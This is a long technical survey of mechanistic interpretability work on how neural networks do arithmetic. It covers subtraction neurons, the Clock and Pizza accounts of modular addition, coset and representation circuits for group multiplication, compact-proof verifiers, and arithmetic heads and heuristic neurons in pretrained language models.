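Here W_E turns tokens into embeddings, W_V^h and W_O^h belong to head h, and W_in maps into the MLP layer. Vectors are rows, so the steps run from left to right. The entry in row t and column i is how much head h adds to the input of neuron i when it attends fully to token t. Plotting one column against the numbers 0 to 99 shows how the neuron responds to each number the head could read.

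For a question a−b, the neuron's total input, called its pre-activation, is

n_i(a, b) = Σ_h [A_{h,a} W_neur^h(a, i) + A_{h,b} W_neur^h(b, i)] + constant

where A_{h,a} and A_{h,b} are the attention weights on the two numbers. The neuron then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The matrix comes from the weights alone, but the attention weights come from running the model.

The researcher later corrected a subtle bug in the first calculation of W_neur but did not say what it was. The bug makes specific figures from that calculation doubtful, including the finding that a straight line explains 68%, 97%, 89% and 53% of the variation in what heads 0 to 3 contribute to neuron 17. It should not affect the neurons' values in the running model or the ablations. In the corrected version, neuron 17 still received a nearly linear contribution.

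### Neurons that set the sign

At the "=" position, head 2 attends only to a and head 1 only to b, while heads 3 and 0 mostly support them. If the contributions of a and b have opposite slopes, the pre-activation depends only on the difference between a and b. Heads with fixed attention weights can supply this difference, but not a carry.

The researcher fitted each neuron's pre-activation with the line c1(a−b) + c2. For neuron 17 the result was

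n_17 = −0.024(a−b) + 0.126

On 70−30, the neuron's input to ReLU is −0.834, so its output is 0. On 30−70, the input is 1.086, so the neuron is active. Most neurons of this type raise the score of "−" and lower that of "+".

Neuron 17 switches on when a−b falls below 5.25, before the answer becomes negative. This early start helps because the model gives "+" a higher score than "−" by default. When the researcher zeroed the embeddings of both numbers, "+" scored 18.6 and "−" scored 6.21, and the neurons have to overcome that gap by the time b exceeds a by 1. If this account is correct, wrong signs should cluster where b is only slightly larger than a. The model gets about 1.5% of signs wrong, and checking a and b in those questions would test the prediction.

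For the ablation, the researcher classed a neuron as important for the sign if the absolute value of its fitted slope was above 0.001, which gave 270 of the 512 neurons. Zeroing these 270 reduced accuracy on the sign from 98.55% to 12.7%, while zeroing the other 242 left it at 98.53%. As a group, the 270 neurons are therefore both necessary and sufficient for the sign, given the rest of the network.

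A model that had only lost track of which number is larger could answer "+" every time and be right on 50.5% of all questions. The ablated model scored 12.7%, so it must often output the wrong sign or something that isn't a sign at all. Zeroing so many neurons probably also removed a steady contribution that the model needs to default to "+". Mean ablation would preserve that contribution, so accuracy should then fall only to about 50%.

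A third intervention tested the linear description by replacing the pre-activations of all 512 neurons with their fitted lines. Accuracy fell only to 97.93%. This is better evidence than finding a signal that tracks the sign, because a model may not use that signal. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025), pretrained models often left out the minus sign even though probes (simple classifiers trained on their internal states) could predict the correct sign almost perfectly.

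### Neurons that set the size of the difference

At the next position, head 3 attends to the larger number and head 0 to the smaller one, so the model can use one calculation for positive and negative answers instead of the separate MD and ND of Quirke and colleagues. The researcher describes the choice as depending on the sign token, with head 3 attending to a after "+" and to b after "−". A head that selected the larger number would behave the same way on correctly signed questions. The wrong-sign prompt suggested for SGN would distinguish these explanations. With "−" placed after 46−16=, head 3 should switch to 16 if it depends on the sign and stay on 46 if it depends on size.

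Many neurons at this position respond to the numbers in waves. Their main frequencies are 0.33, 0.39 and 0.48 cycles per unit, so the patterns repeat roughly every 3.0, 2.6 and 2.1 numbers. For a ≥ b, the researcher fitted the pre-activation of each neuron as

m(a−b) + c + A1 cos(2πfa + φ1) + A2 cos(2πfb + φ2)

with one main frequency f per neuron. For a < b, the same formula applies with the numbers swapped.

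A sum of two waves does not yet depend on the difference alone. According to the researcher, ReLU also produces the product of the two waves, and

cos x cos y = ½ cos(x−y) + ½ cos(x+y)

The first term on the right depends on a−b and the second on a+b. If the neurons' output weights cancel the second term and add a matching wave over the possible answers c, each frequency gives its highest score where c equals the difference. Other answers may fit one frequency well, but only the correct one fits all three exactly. (Networks that learn modular addition use similar waves.)

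The evidence for these steps varies in strength:

| Claim | Basis in weights and plots | Intervention | Accuracy or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 0 and 3 each read one number | attention patterns | fix their attention on those numbers and switch off heads 1 and 2 | loss from 0.0181 to 0.0168 |
| Each pre-activation is a line plus waves | fitted curves | replace all pre-activations with the fits | accuracy from 99.94% to 99.92% |
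| ReLU multiplies the waves | fitted curves | replace all activations with the predicted form | accuracy falls to 19.79%, or to 98.79% with larger products |
| Output weights cancel the a+b terms | output weights, and scores that vary with a−b | none | untested |

The third claim is the weakest of those tested. The predicted form failed until the researcher doubled the product terms and multiplied them by π, a factor that no derivation supplied. The product terms may well matter, but the formula does not yet explain how strong they are.

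For the size of the difference, the researcher replaced values with fitted curves but did not ablate any group of neurons, which could test a sharper prediction. If the outputs of the neurons tuned to 0.48 were replaced with their averages, the other two frequencies would hardly distinguish the correct answer from one that is 18 away, because 0.33 × 18 = 5.94 and 0.39 × 18 = 7.02 are both close to whole numbers of cycles. Wrong answers should therefore often be off by 18. Removing the neurons tuned to 0.33 should instead produce errors of 23, since 0.39 × 23 = 8.97 and 0.48 × 23 = 11.04. These figures assume that the remaining frequencies count equally and ignore the linear terms, which could reduce the number of errors. If the neurons merely passed on a and b, there would be no reason to expect errors at these distances.

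### Precision and mixed neurons

Kruthoff's wide models show that neuron-level ablation can separate computations that share a layer, and results beyond small models support this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in a language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B still reaches 86% accuracy on addition when all but 28 neurons in one layer are set to zero, compared with 95% for the intact model.

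Studying individual neurons instead of larger components can also change how much addition and subtraction appear to share. Quirke and colleagues found that many nodes serve both operations, while *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that only 9% to 20% of the top 100 neurons for each operation overlapped in pretrained models. The models are too different for a direct comparison, but both results are compatible with shared heads that only deliver digits.

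A neuron's name may cover only part of what the neuron does, in which case ablating it causes damage unrelated to the name. In a language example from *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), ablating neurons that did not distinguish between the meanings of "match" harmed both meanings equally, while ablating selective neurons was 5.5 times more targeted.

In the subtraction model, many neurons show both a linear trend and waves. The researcher noted this but set it aside when analyzing the sign, and suggested that neurons with strong waves at "=" probably help with the number. In a one-layer model, their activity at "=" cannot affect the number, but the same neurons run again at the sign token, where their waves can help with it. A neuron may therefore help set the sign at one position and the size of the difference at the next. Ablating it at one position at a time, rather than at both, would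 separate these effects.

The problem is harder within a single position. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes changing a neuron only while its activation lies in the range associated with one concept. This suits neurons whose concepts occupy different ranges, but a wave added to a sloping line covers the same values as the line. Another way is to remove one term of the fitted formula and keep the rest. The researcher did half of this test at "=" by keeping only the linear terms, which left the sign nearly intact. The other half would replace each linear term with its average and keep the waves. If the linear terms alone determine the sign, accuracy on the sign should then drop to about 50%.

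## Modular addition and group multiplication: rival accounts of the same networks

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock face, p is 12, and 10 + 5 = 3. Small networks that learn this task use waves much like those in the subtraction model above. Researchers agree on most of what the networks' weights contain but still disagree about which algorithm the networks run, even though several of the competing accounts have passed ablation tests.

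### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. As in the subtraction model, each number is a single token. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the model learned to answer the rest.

In their account, the network treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, the frequency, the number a has the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/p. Adding p to a number adds k full turns, so the wrap-around happens by itself. Call the angles of a and b α and β, so that α+β is the angle of the sum. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines the two:

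cos(α+β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α+β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

It then gives each candidate answer c, whose angle is γ, the score cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which it can calculate as

cos(α+β−γ) = cos(α+β) cos γ + sin(α+β) sin γ

Each frequency gives a candidate answer c a score that is highest when c equals a+b modulo p. The network adds these scores across a few frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total. Each score is only a weighted sum, which the final matrices can compute. Combining a and b is harder because it requires multiplying a signal from a by a signal from b.

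Take 3+5 modulo 7. At k = 1 the angles are 154.3° and 257.1°. They add up to 411.4°, or 51.4° after a full turn, which is the angle of 1. The scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | **1.00** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

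One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but with p = 7 a second one raises its lead over the closest wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60. With p = 113, a single frequency gives almost no lead. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores removes the near-tie. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relies on five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

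### Removing and keeping frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by replacing or deleting parts of the computation and measuring the loss. Guessing uniformly among the 113 possible answers would give a loss of 4.7.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted products of waves | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the neurons' terms in cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
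| Keep only the key frequencies in the answer scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions of MLP activity that carry the key frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did not raise it at all. Four networks trained from other seeds used different key frequencies, three or four each, and behaved the same way. Removing their key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and keeping only those frequencies lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

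These frequencies are therefore necessary and sufficient, and the improvement suggests that the rest of the signal was noise. Few ablations in arithmetic networks give such a clean result. But it is weak evidence about how the network forms the products, because any set of scores that depends only on a+b−c is a sum of waves in a+b−c, whatever mechanism produced it. It is surprising, however, that five of the 56 frequencies are enough.

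Nanda and colleagues found that the attention weight in each of the four heads varies with a and b as a wave of a single frequency. A head multiplies its attention weights by what it reads, and two of the heads read mainly the frequency of their own attention wave. These two produce the required products, one for frequency 35 and the other for 52. The remaining two heads read all five key frequencies, but their attention waves are opposite and cancel, so together they mainly amplify the embeddings, and the products for the other three frequencies must come from the MLP layer. The original account did not explain how that layer produces them, as Yip and colleagues object in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024).

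### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the Clock and describe a second one, the Pizza. They compared two transformers trained to add modulo 59, a standard one-layer model and one with constant attention. Heads with constant attention always give every position the same weight, so they can add the two embeddings but not multiply them.

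The Pizza starts from the average of the two points on the circle. With w for w_k, this is

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The average lies inside the circle, in a direction given by half the angle of the sum. To get the answer, the network has to double that angle and ignore the sign of the first factor. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can form absolute values in pairs: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two algorithms then give these scores:

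Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza less confident when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Four questions modulo 7 that all have the answer 1 show the effect at k = 1:

| Question | Clock score for 1 | Pizza score for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4+4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
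| 0+1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3+5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2+6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

A Pizza network can still answer every problem correctly by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

The embeddings can't distinguish the two algorithms, because both start from the same circle. Frequency ablations can't either, because both kinds of network fail without their key frequencies and work when little else is kept. Keeping only the terms in a+b would hide the difference by replacing the Pizza's extra factor with its average over all values of a−b, about 0.64. An ideal Pizza network would then produce exactly the Clock's pattern of scores. The questions it had handled least well would become easier, and its loss would probably fall, as it did for Nanda and colleagues. How well a formula fits the scores is a better guide, but only when there is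 a rival formula to compare. The Clock formula would explain roughly 80% of the variation in an ideal Pizza network's scores, which might look like a success if the Pizza formula were unknown.

Zhong and colleagues therefore measured properties on which the two formulas disagree.

| Measurement | Standard model | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity: how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b | 33% | 99% |
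| Distance irrelevance: spread of the correct answer's score among questions with the same a−b, relative to its spread over all questions | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the embeddings' first six principal components (three circles) | 100% | 91.4% |

Gradient symmetricity is the weakest evidence of the three. A model that only adds the two embeddings will respond to them almost identically whatever it computes afterwards, so the architecture largely guarantees the 99% figure. Distance irrelevance directly tests for the Pizza algorithm's extra factor, and Zhong and colleagues treat it as decisive.

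The most informative intervention kept only one circle. The constant-attention model then answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a−b, while the standard model's accuracy did not depend on a−b. On three isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention model's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The Pizza account predicts which questions will fail as well as how many, much as a claim about a carry should predict which digit will be 1 too low.

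Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and normal attention in varying proportions and found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock as the share of normal attention grew. Wider models switched at a higher share. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did.

### Two algorithms or one?

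McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one find a sum modulo 6 from its remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3. If a sum is odd and leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, then modulo 6 it is in both {1, 3, 5} and {1, 4}, so it must be 1. These sets are called cosets.

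A prime like 7 has no smaller factors to use, but the waves provide approximate substitutes. In the table for 3+5, the scores at k = 1 are positive for 0, 1 and 2, and those at k = 2 are positive for 1, 4 and 5. Again, only 1 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call {1, 4, 5} an approximate coset because its members are neighbours on the circle when counted in steps of 4.

Their evidence comes from the neurons. They describe a "simple neuron" that computes

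ReLU[cos(w(a−s)) + cos(w(b−t))]

and adds to the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(w(c−s−t)), where s and t are shifts particular to that neuron. In standard transformers, constant-attention transformers and plain MLP networks alike, this form fitted the input of nearly every first-layer neuron. In the MLP networks, replacing the neurons in every layer with fitted waves left accuracy at 100%. The later layers of deeper transformers also needed terms in a+b.

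This result challenges the Clock account more than the common name does. The input to a simple neuron contains no product of a and b. If the description also holds for the standard model, that model's attention heads do little of the multiplication that Zhong and colleagues consider essential to the Clock, and the ReLU neurons do most of it in both kinds of network.

The formula also shows how the same neurons could produce either pattern. If s equals t in each neuron, the input becomes 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 − ws). The difference a−b then affects only how strongly the neuron responds, and summing many neurons with evenly spread shifts gives the Pizza's scores. Yip and colleagues describe this sum as numerical integration, since the neurons act like sample points under a curve. If s and t vary independently, the dependence on a−b averages out and the sum has the Clock's form. Constant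 attention forces s and t to be equal because it adds the two embeddings before they reach any neuron.

It is less clear how much the new name explains. A cosine is positive on a run of neighbouring angles, and such a run is an approximate coset when the numbers are in the right order. The theorem that these neurons activate only on approximate cosets therefore nearly restates that they are waves. Other parts of the account have more content. It predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of p, and the number in trained networks followed that curve closely. With the composite modulus 66, networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem, but dropped this idea because many networks learned only one such frequency alongside others that did not divide the modulus.

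*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) uses geometry to argue for a unified account of these networks. Two angles specify a point on a torus, their sum specifies a point on a circle, and the different architectures compute the same map from torus to circle through different intermediate steps. But any accurate network with circular embeddings has to compute this map, so the agreement does not undermine Zhong and colleagues' measurements. Predicting which questions a network will get wrong when only one circle remains still requires knowing whether it is a Clock or a Pizza. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) takes the wave features as established and studies how training produces them from random weights, which it attributes to a "lottery ticket" mechanism.

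### Matrices for any group

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and lets every element be undone. The shuffles of n objects form another group, S_n, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. S_3, the shuffles of three objects, has six elements, and the order of combining them matters.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed one algorithm for all finite groups, based on representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each element x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits it into smaller independent blocks. For example, the elements of S_3 are the six shuffles of the corners of an equilateral triangle, and one representation assigns them three rotations (one of them by zero) and three reflections, each a 2 × 2 matrix.

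In the proposed algorithm, the network embeds x and y as matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each candidate z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xyz⁻¹). The trace is largest when z = xy. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues also adapted the two main ablations, replacing frequencies with representations. Excluded loss measures performance after removing the key representations from the scores, and restricted loss measures it after keeping only those representations.

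### Cosets in the same kind of network

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up for S_5 (120 elements) and S_6 (720 elements) and came to a different conclusion. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a separate embedding for each of the two inputs. Each neuron therefore receives a number L from the first input and a number R from the second, and outputs ReLU(L + R). Stander and colleagues noticed that L and R took only a few distinct values, and that elements with the same value formed a coset.

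S_3 is small enough to show what this means. Write 231 for the shuffle that moves the ball in place 1 to place 2, the ball in place 2 to place 3, and the ball in place 3 to place 1. The shuffles that leave the ball in place 1 where it is are 123 and 132. They form a subgroup, because doing one after the other never moves that ball. Sorting all six shuffles by where they send it gives this subgroup and two more sets of the same size:

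| Ball from place 1 goes to | Shuffles |
|---|---|
| place 1 | 123, 132 |
| place 2 | 213, 231 |
| place 3 | 312, 321 |

These three sets are the cosets of the subgroup. Sorting the shuffles by which ball they send to place 3 gives the cosets of another subgroup: {312, 321} for the ball in place 1, {132, 231} for place 2 and {123, 213} for place 3.

Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two shuffles in a row take a ball from place 1 to place 3. The first shuffle moves the ball from place 1 to some place A, and the second moves the ball in some place B to place 3, so the two shuffles take the ball from 1 to 3 exactly when A and B are the same place. Give places 1, 2 and 3 the values 2, 0 and −2. Let L be the value of A, and let R be minus the value of B. Then L + R is 0 if A and B are the same place, and positive or negative otherwise.

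With 231 followed by 132, the ball goes from 1 to 2 to 3, and L + R = 0 − 0 = 0. With 231 followed by 213, it goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, and L + R = 0 + 2 = 2, so the neuron is active. An active neuron therefore rules out one possible move. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so this neuron misses the mismatches that produce them, but a second neuron with both signs reversed detects those. Nine such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, identify the combined shuffle. In S_5 there are 25 tests, and in Stander and colleagues' example, a neuron's inputs take the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Every network they trained also had at least two neurons that tracked whether the combined shuffle takes an even or an odd number of swaps.

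This circuit does not multiply matrices, but the representation ablations cannot rule out matrix multiplication. The values 2, 0 and −2 average to zero over the cosets, and any such function lies entirely within the triangle representation of S_3. Deleting that representation from the scores would therefore disable the coset circuit, and keeping only that representation would preserve it. As with the Clock and the Pizza, the ablation identifies the signal the network depends on but not the procedure that uses it.

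Each account leaves some observations unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues do not predict that L and R will be constant on cosets, since most combinations of a representation's matrix entries are not. They also found that networks trained on S_5 learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, which an account based on matrix size does not explain.

The coset account does not predict that each neuron will use a single irreducible representation. The neuron above would compute the same sums if the values for L were 7, 5 and 3 and every value of R were lowered by 5. Its inputs would still be constant on cosets, but each would contain a constant part, which belongs to a different representation. A preference for small weights might explain why networks avoid this particular case. But for many subgroups, functions on the cosets mix several representations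 even without a constant part.

### One circuit with both properties

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combined the two accounts. Their central object is a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. In S_3 the three corners of the triangle are a ρ-set. For vectors b and b′ from such a set and a fixed direction a, one neuron has the inputs and output weights

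L(x) = b·ρ(x)a, R(y) = −a·ρ(y)b′, output weight for z = −b·ρ(z)b′

L is a combination of matrix entries from one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. It is also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, because it depends only on which corner x⁻¹ sends b to. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties has this form. Neither earlier account specified that there is one neuron for each pair (b, b′) and that all the neurons share the same a.

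The triangle shows why the sum of these neurons gives the right answer. For a candidate z, let g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹. This is the element that does nothing exactly when z = xy. With corners at distance 1 from the centre, adding up the nine neurons gives

score(z) = constant − 3/2 × Σ_b ReLU[a·(ρ(g)b − b)]

For the correct answer, g moves no corner, so nothing is subtracted. A wrong answer loses points for every corner that g moves forward along a. If a lies on one of the triangle's axes of symmetry, one wrong answer ties with the correct one. The score depends on x, y and z only through g, so the correct answer leads by the same margin on every question.

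This circuit also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others of equal size. In S_5, the smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the representation that networks learn often and ten for the other, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

Researchers still describe these networks in different terms, despite work unifying the accounts. McCracken and colleagues found approximate cosets in modular addition, the only task they tested, and conjecture that networks trained on any group learn coset circuits. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) instead extends the representation account to modular multiplication, where some numbers have no inverse. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) likewise treats irreducible representations as the natural features for any finite group.

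### Turning an explanation into a guaranteed bound

Wu and colleagues scored the rival accounts with compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so overclaiming cannot improve an account's score. The simplest verifier ignores the explanation and runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy. A good explanation should allow a bound nearly as high with less computation.

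For the ρ-set account, the verifier works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the correct answer leads in the idealised network. Because the lead is the same on every question, one run is enough.
3. For each question, it calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in a way that reduces this lead.
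4. It counts the questions on which the lead is larger than that limit.

If the idealised lead is 5 and the real scores can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the question doesn't count, even if the network answers it correctly.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on S_5.

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
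|---|---|---|
| Every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |

The coset account fails because it leaves too much unspecified. It requires L and R to cancel when the combined element is in a certain set but doesn't specify how large their sum must be otherwise. In the S_3 neuron, the values 1, 0.99 and −1.99 fit the account as well as 2, 0 and −2 do, but with the first set, one kind of mismatch produces an activity of only 0.01. The account also specifies little about the output weights and nothing about the bias. The verifier can't assume anything the explanation doesn't supply, so it has to allow for the worst case in the sum, the output weights and the bias, and the possible error exceeds the lead.

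The guarantee for ρ-sets averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that in many of these networks, either the direction a varied between neurons that should share it or some pairs (b, b′) had no neuron. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the guarantee averaged 91.7%. All 100 networks answered every question correctly and had neurons that used single representations and were constant on cosets, so neither accuracy nor those properties would have shown that the explanation covered only about half the networks.

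Ablations may not distinguish the coset account from the ρ-set account. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' causal interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction as before. Many circuits would respond to such tests in the same way. For example, under both the coset account and the ρ-set formula, the network should still work when the signs of both L and R are reversed, but fail when only one is.

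A low bound is weaker evidence than a high one. Wu and colleagues wrote the coset verifier, and they acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. A proponent of cosets could perhaps get a better figure by stating the account more precisely, although the added precision would be part of the explanation. The proofs for S_5 are useful for grading explanations but aren't needed as a guarantee, because checking all 14,400 possible inputs takes about two seconds. A guarantee would be useful in larger networks, but Gross and colleagues expect small unexplained deviations to be the main difficulty there, because a worst-case calculation has to assume that they all add up in the same direction.

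## Pretrained language models: attention heads, heuristic neurons and the number helix

The networks described so far learned only arithmetic. A pretrained language model learns arithmetic while learning to predict ordinary text, so a component that matters for addition may have many other uses. Many of these models also tokenize numbers differently. Llama 3 turns every whole number up to 999 into a single token, so 226−68= has four tokens and no head can attend to the units digits alone. To compute a borrow, the model would first have to extract the digits from each number's vector.

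### Heads that fetch the numbers

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) made what they believed was the first attempt to explain arithmetic in transformer language models through their internal components. Later studies found the same general process, in which attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last token and MLP layers there compute the answer.

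Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, tested individual attention heads. They took a head's output on a sentence such as "42 plus 34 is equal to", replaced it with the head's output on "42 nothing 34 is equal to", and measured the change in the correct answer's score. In LLaMA2-7B, fewer than 5% of the 1,024 heads had a noticeable effect. Some of these attend to the numbers and others to the operator. Almost the same heads mattered for addition and subtraction, although their effects differed in size.

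Both sentences in this test contain 42 and 34. A head that copied the first number in any text would give nearly the same output on both, so patching would not identify it. The number-reading heads that Zhang and colleagues found must therefore behave differently when the sentence requires a calculation.

They then removed the ten most important heads by mean ablation and repeated the search on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Six of the ten heads were the same for both tasks.

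| Heads removed | Change in accuracy, simple calculations | Change in accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for the task in question | −69% | −65% |
| The six on both lists | −56% | −52% |
| The four found only for GSM8K | −2% | −26% |

Removing randomly chosen heads changed accuracy on simple calculations by at most about 2%. The four heads in the last row are a better control because they do matter for something. They attend mostly to words and punctuation, and simple calculations hardly need them. Removing the key heads also left the model's score on humanities questions almost unchanged (42.6%, down from 42.9%). So the shared heads are fairly specific to calculation, but these results don't show that the heads themselves calculate.

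A later experiment suggests that the central attention heads in a pretrained model don't compute borrows. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama3-8B needs only six heads for addition and six for subtraction, four of them shared. Three heads serve all four basic operations, and they attend to the first number, the operator and the second number respectively. The circuit still worked when the researchers stopped earlier attention from bringing information into the token position that each head reads, so what each of these heads copies depends on one token. A borrow depends on both numbers, so none of the three can be supplying one. The evidence from the small models was weaker, because a head shared by addition and subtraction might have been computing SA and MD or just passing on the digits.

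Removing a single attention head can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on arithmetic. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) reports the effect of zeroing each of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads in turn. For 976 of them, average accuracy on two-digit arithmetic fell by at most 2%, but zeroing head 22 of layer 17 lowered accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%. Zero ablation may exaggerate how much the model relies on that head, but evidently no backup head fully replaces it.

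Heads can also carry a number that appears nowhere in the prompt. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave a model several pairs of numbers in which the second was always larger than the first by the same k, then a new number to complete. With the pairs 5, 8 and 12, 15, for instance, the model has to work out that k is 3. In Llama-3-8B-instruct, they traced this ability to three heads, and within each head to a six-dimensional space. Four dimensions follow the units digit in waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, and the other two follow the approximate size. Since k is the difference between the numbers in a pair, this signal is closer to a subtraction feature than a copied operand is. The same periods appear in the number helix below.

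### Neurons named after number patterns

If attention heads mostly deliver the numbers, the MLP layers must do the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues looked for it in individual neurons, mainly in Llama3-8B, with numbers from 0 to 300. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value from another random question and ranked the neurons by the effect. For each operation, they kept the top 200 neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers, 3,200 in total. They plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and saw patterns that a person could describe. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is most active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range.

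Nikankin and colleagues call such a pattern a heuristic and define five types.

| Type | What the neuron responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number within an interval | answer from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | a remainder | first number is even |
| Pattern | particular digits in particular places | answer ends in 64 |
| Identical operands | two equal numbers | a−a, where the neuron promotes 0 |
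| Multi-result | a few unrelated answers (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

None of these rules solves a problem alone, but a few together can. For 226−68, the range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A hypothetical neuron for answers ending in 8 would cut them to 158, 168 and 178, and a second hypothetical neuron, for answers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, would leave only 158. Real neurons only raise or lower the scores of answers, so the model outputs the answer with the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", and contrast it both with a general algorithm and with memorising every answer.

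The names come from an automated rule. Let H be the set of k questions that fit a heuristic. The program lists the k questions on which the neuron is most active and calculates

score = (number of questions on both lists) / k

A neuron counts as a heuristic neuron if its score for a heuristic is at least 0.6. For heuristics about the answer, the program first multiplies the neuron's activity by how strongly its output weights promote the correct answer, then computes the score. By this rule, 91% of the 3,200 neurons implement at least one heuristic.

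How impressive this is depends on the heuristic. Only one number in ten ends in 8, so a neuron whose activity is unrelated to final digits would score about 0.1 for "first number ends in 8". For "first number is even", it would score about 0.5, not far below the threshold. The program also tests each neuron against many heuristics, including 83 different remainders for each operand and for the answer. The share of unimportant neurons that match a heuristic under the same rule would be a useful baseline for the 91%.

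### Removing neurons by name

The faithfulness test comes before the names. Nikankin and colleagues kept a circuit c, replaced everything else with averages, and calculated

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(nothing kept)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing kept))

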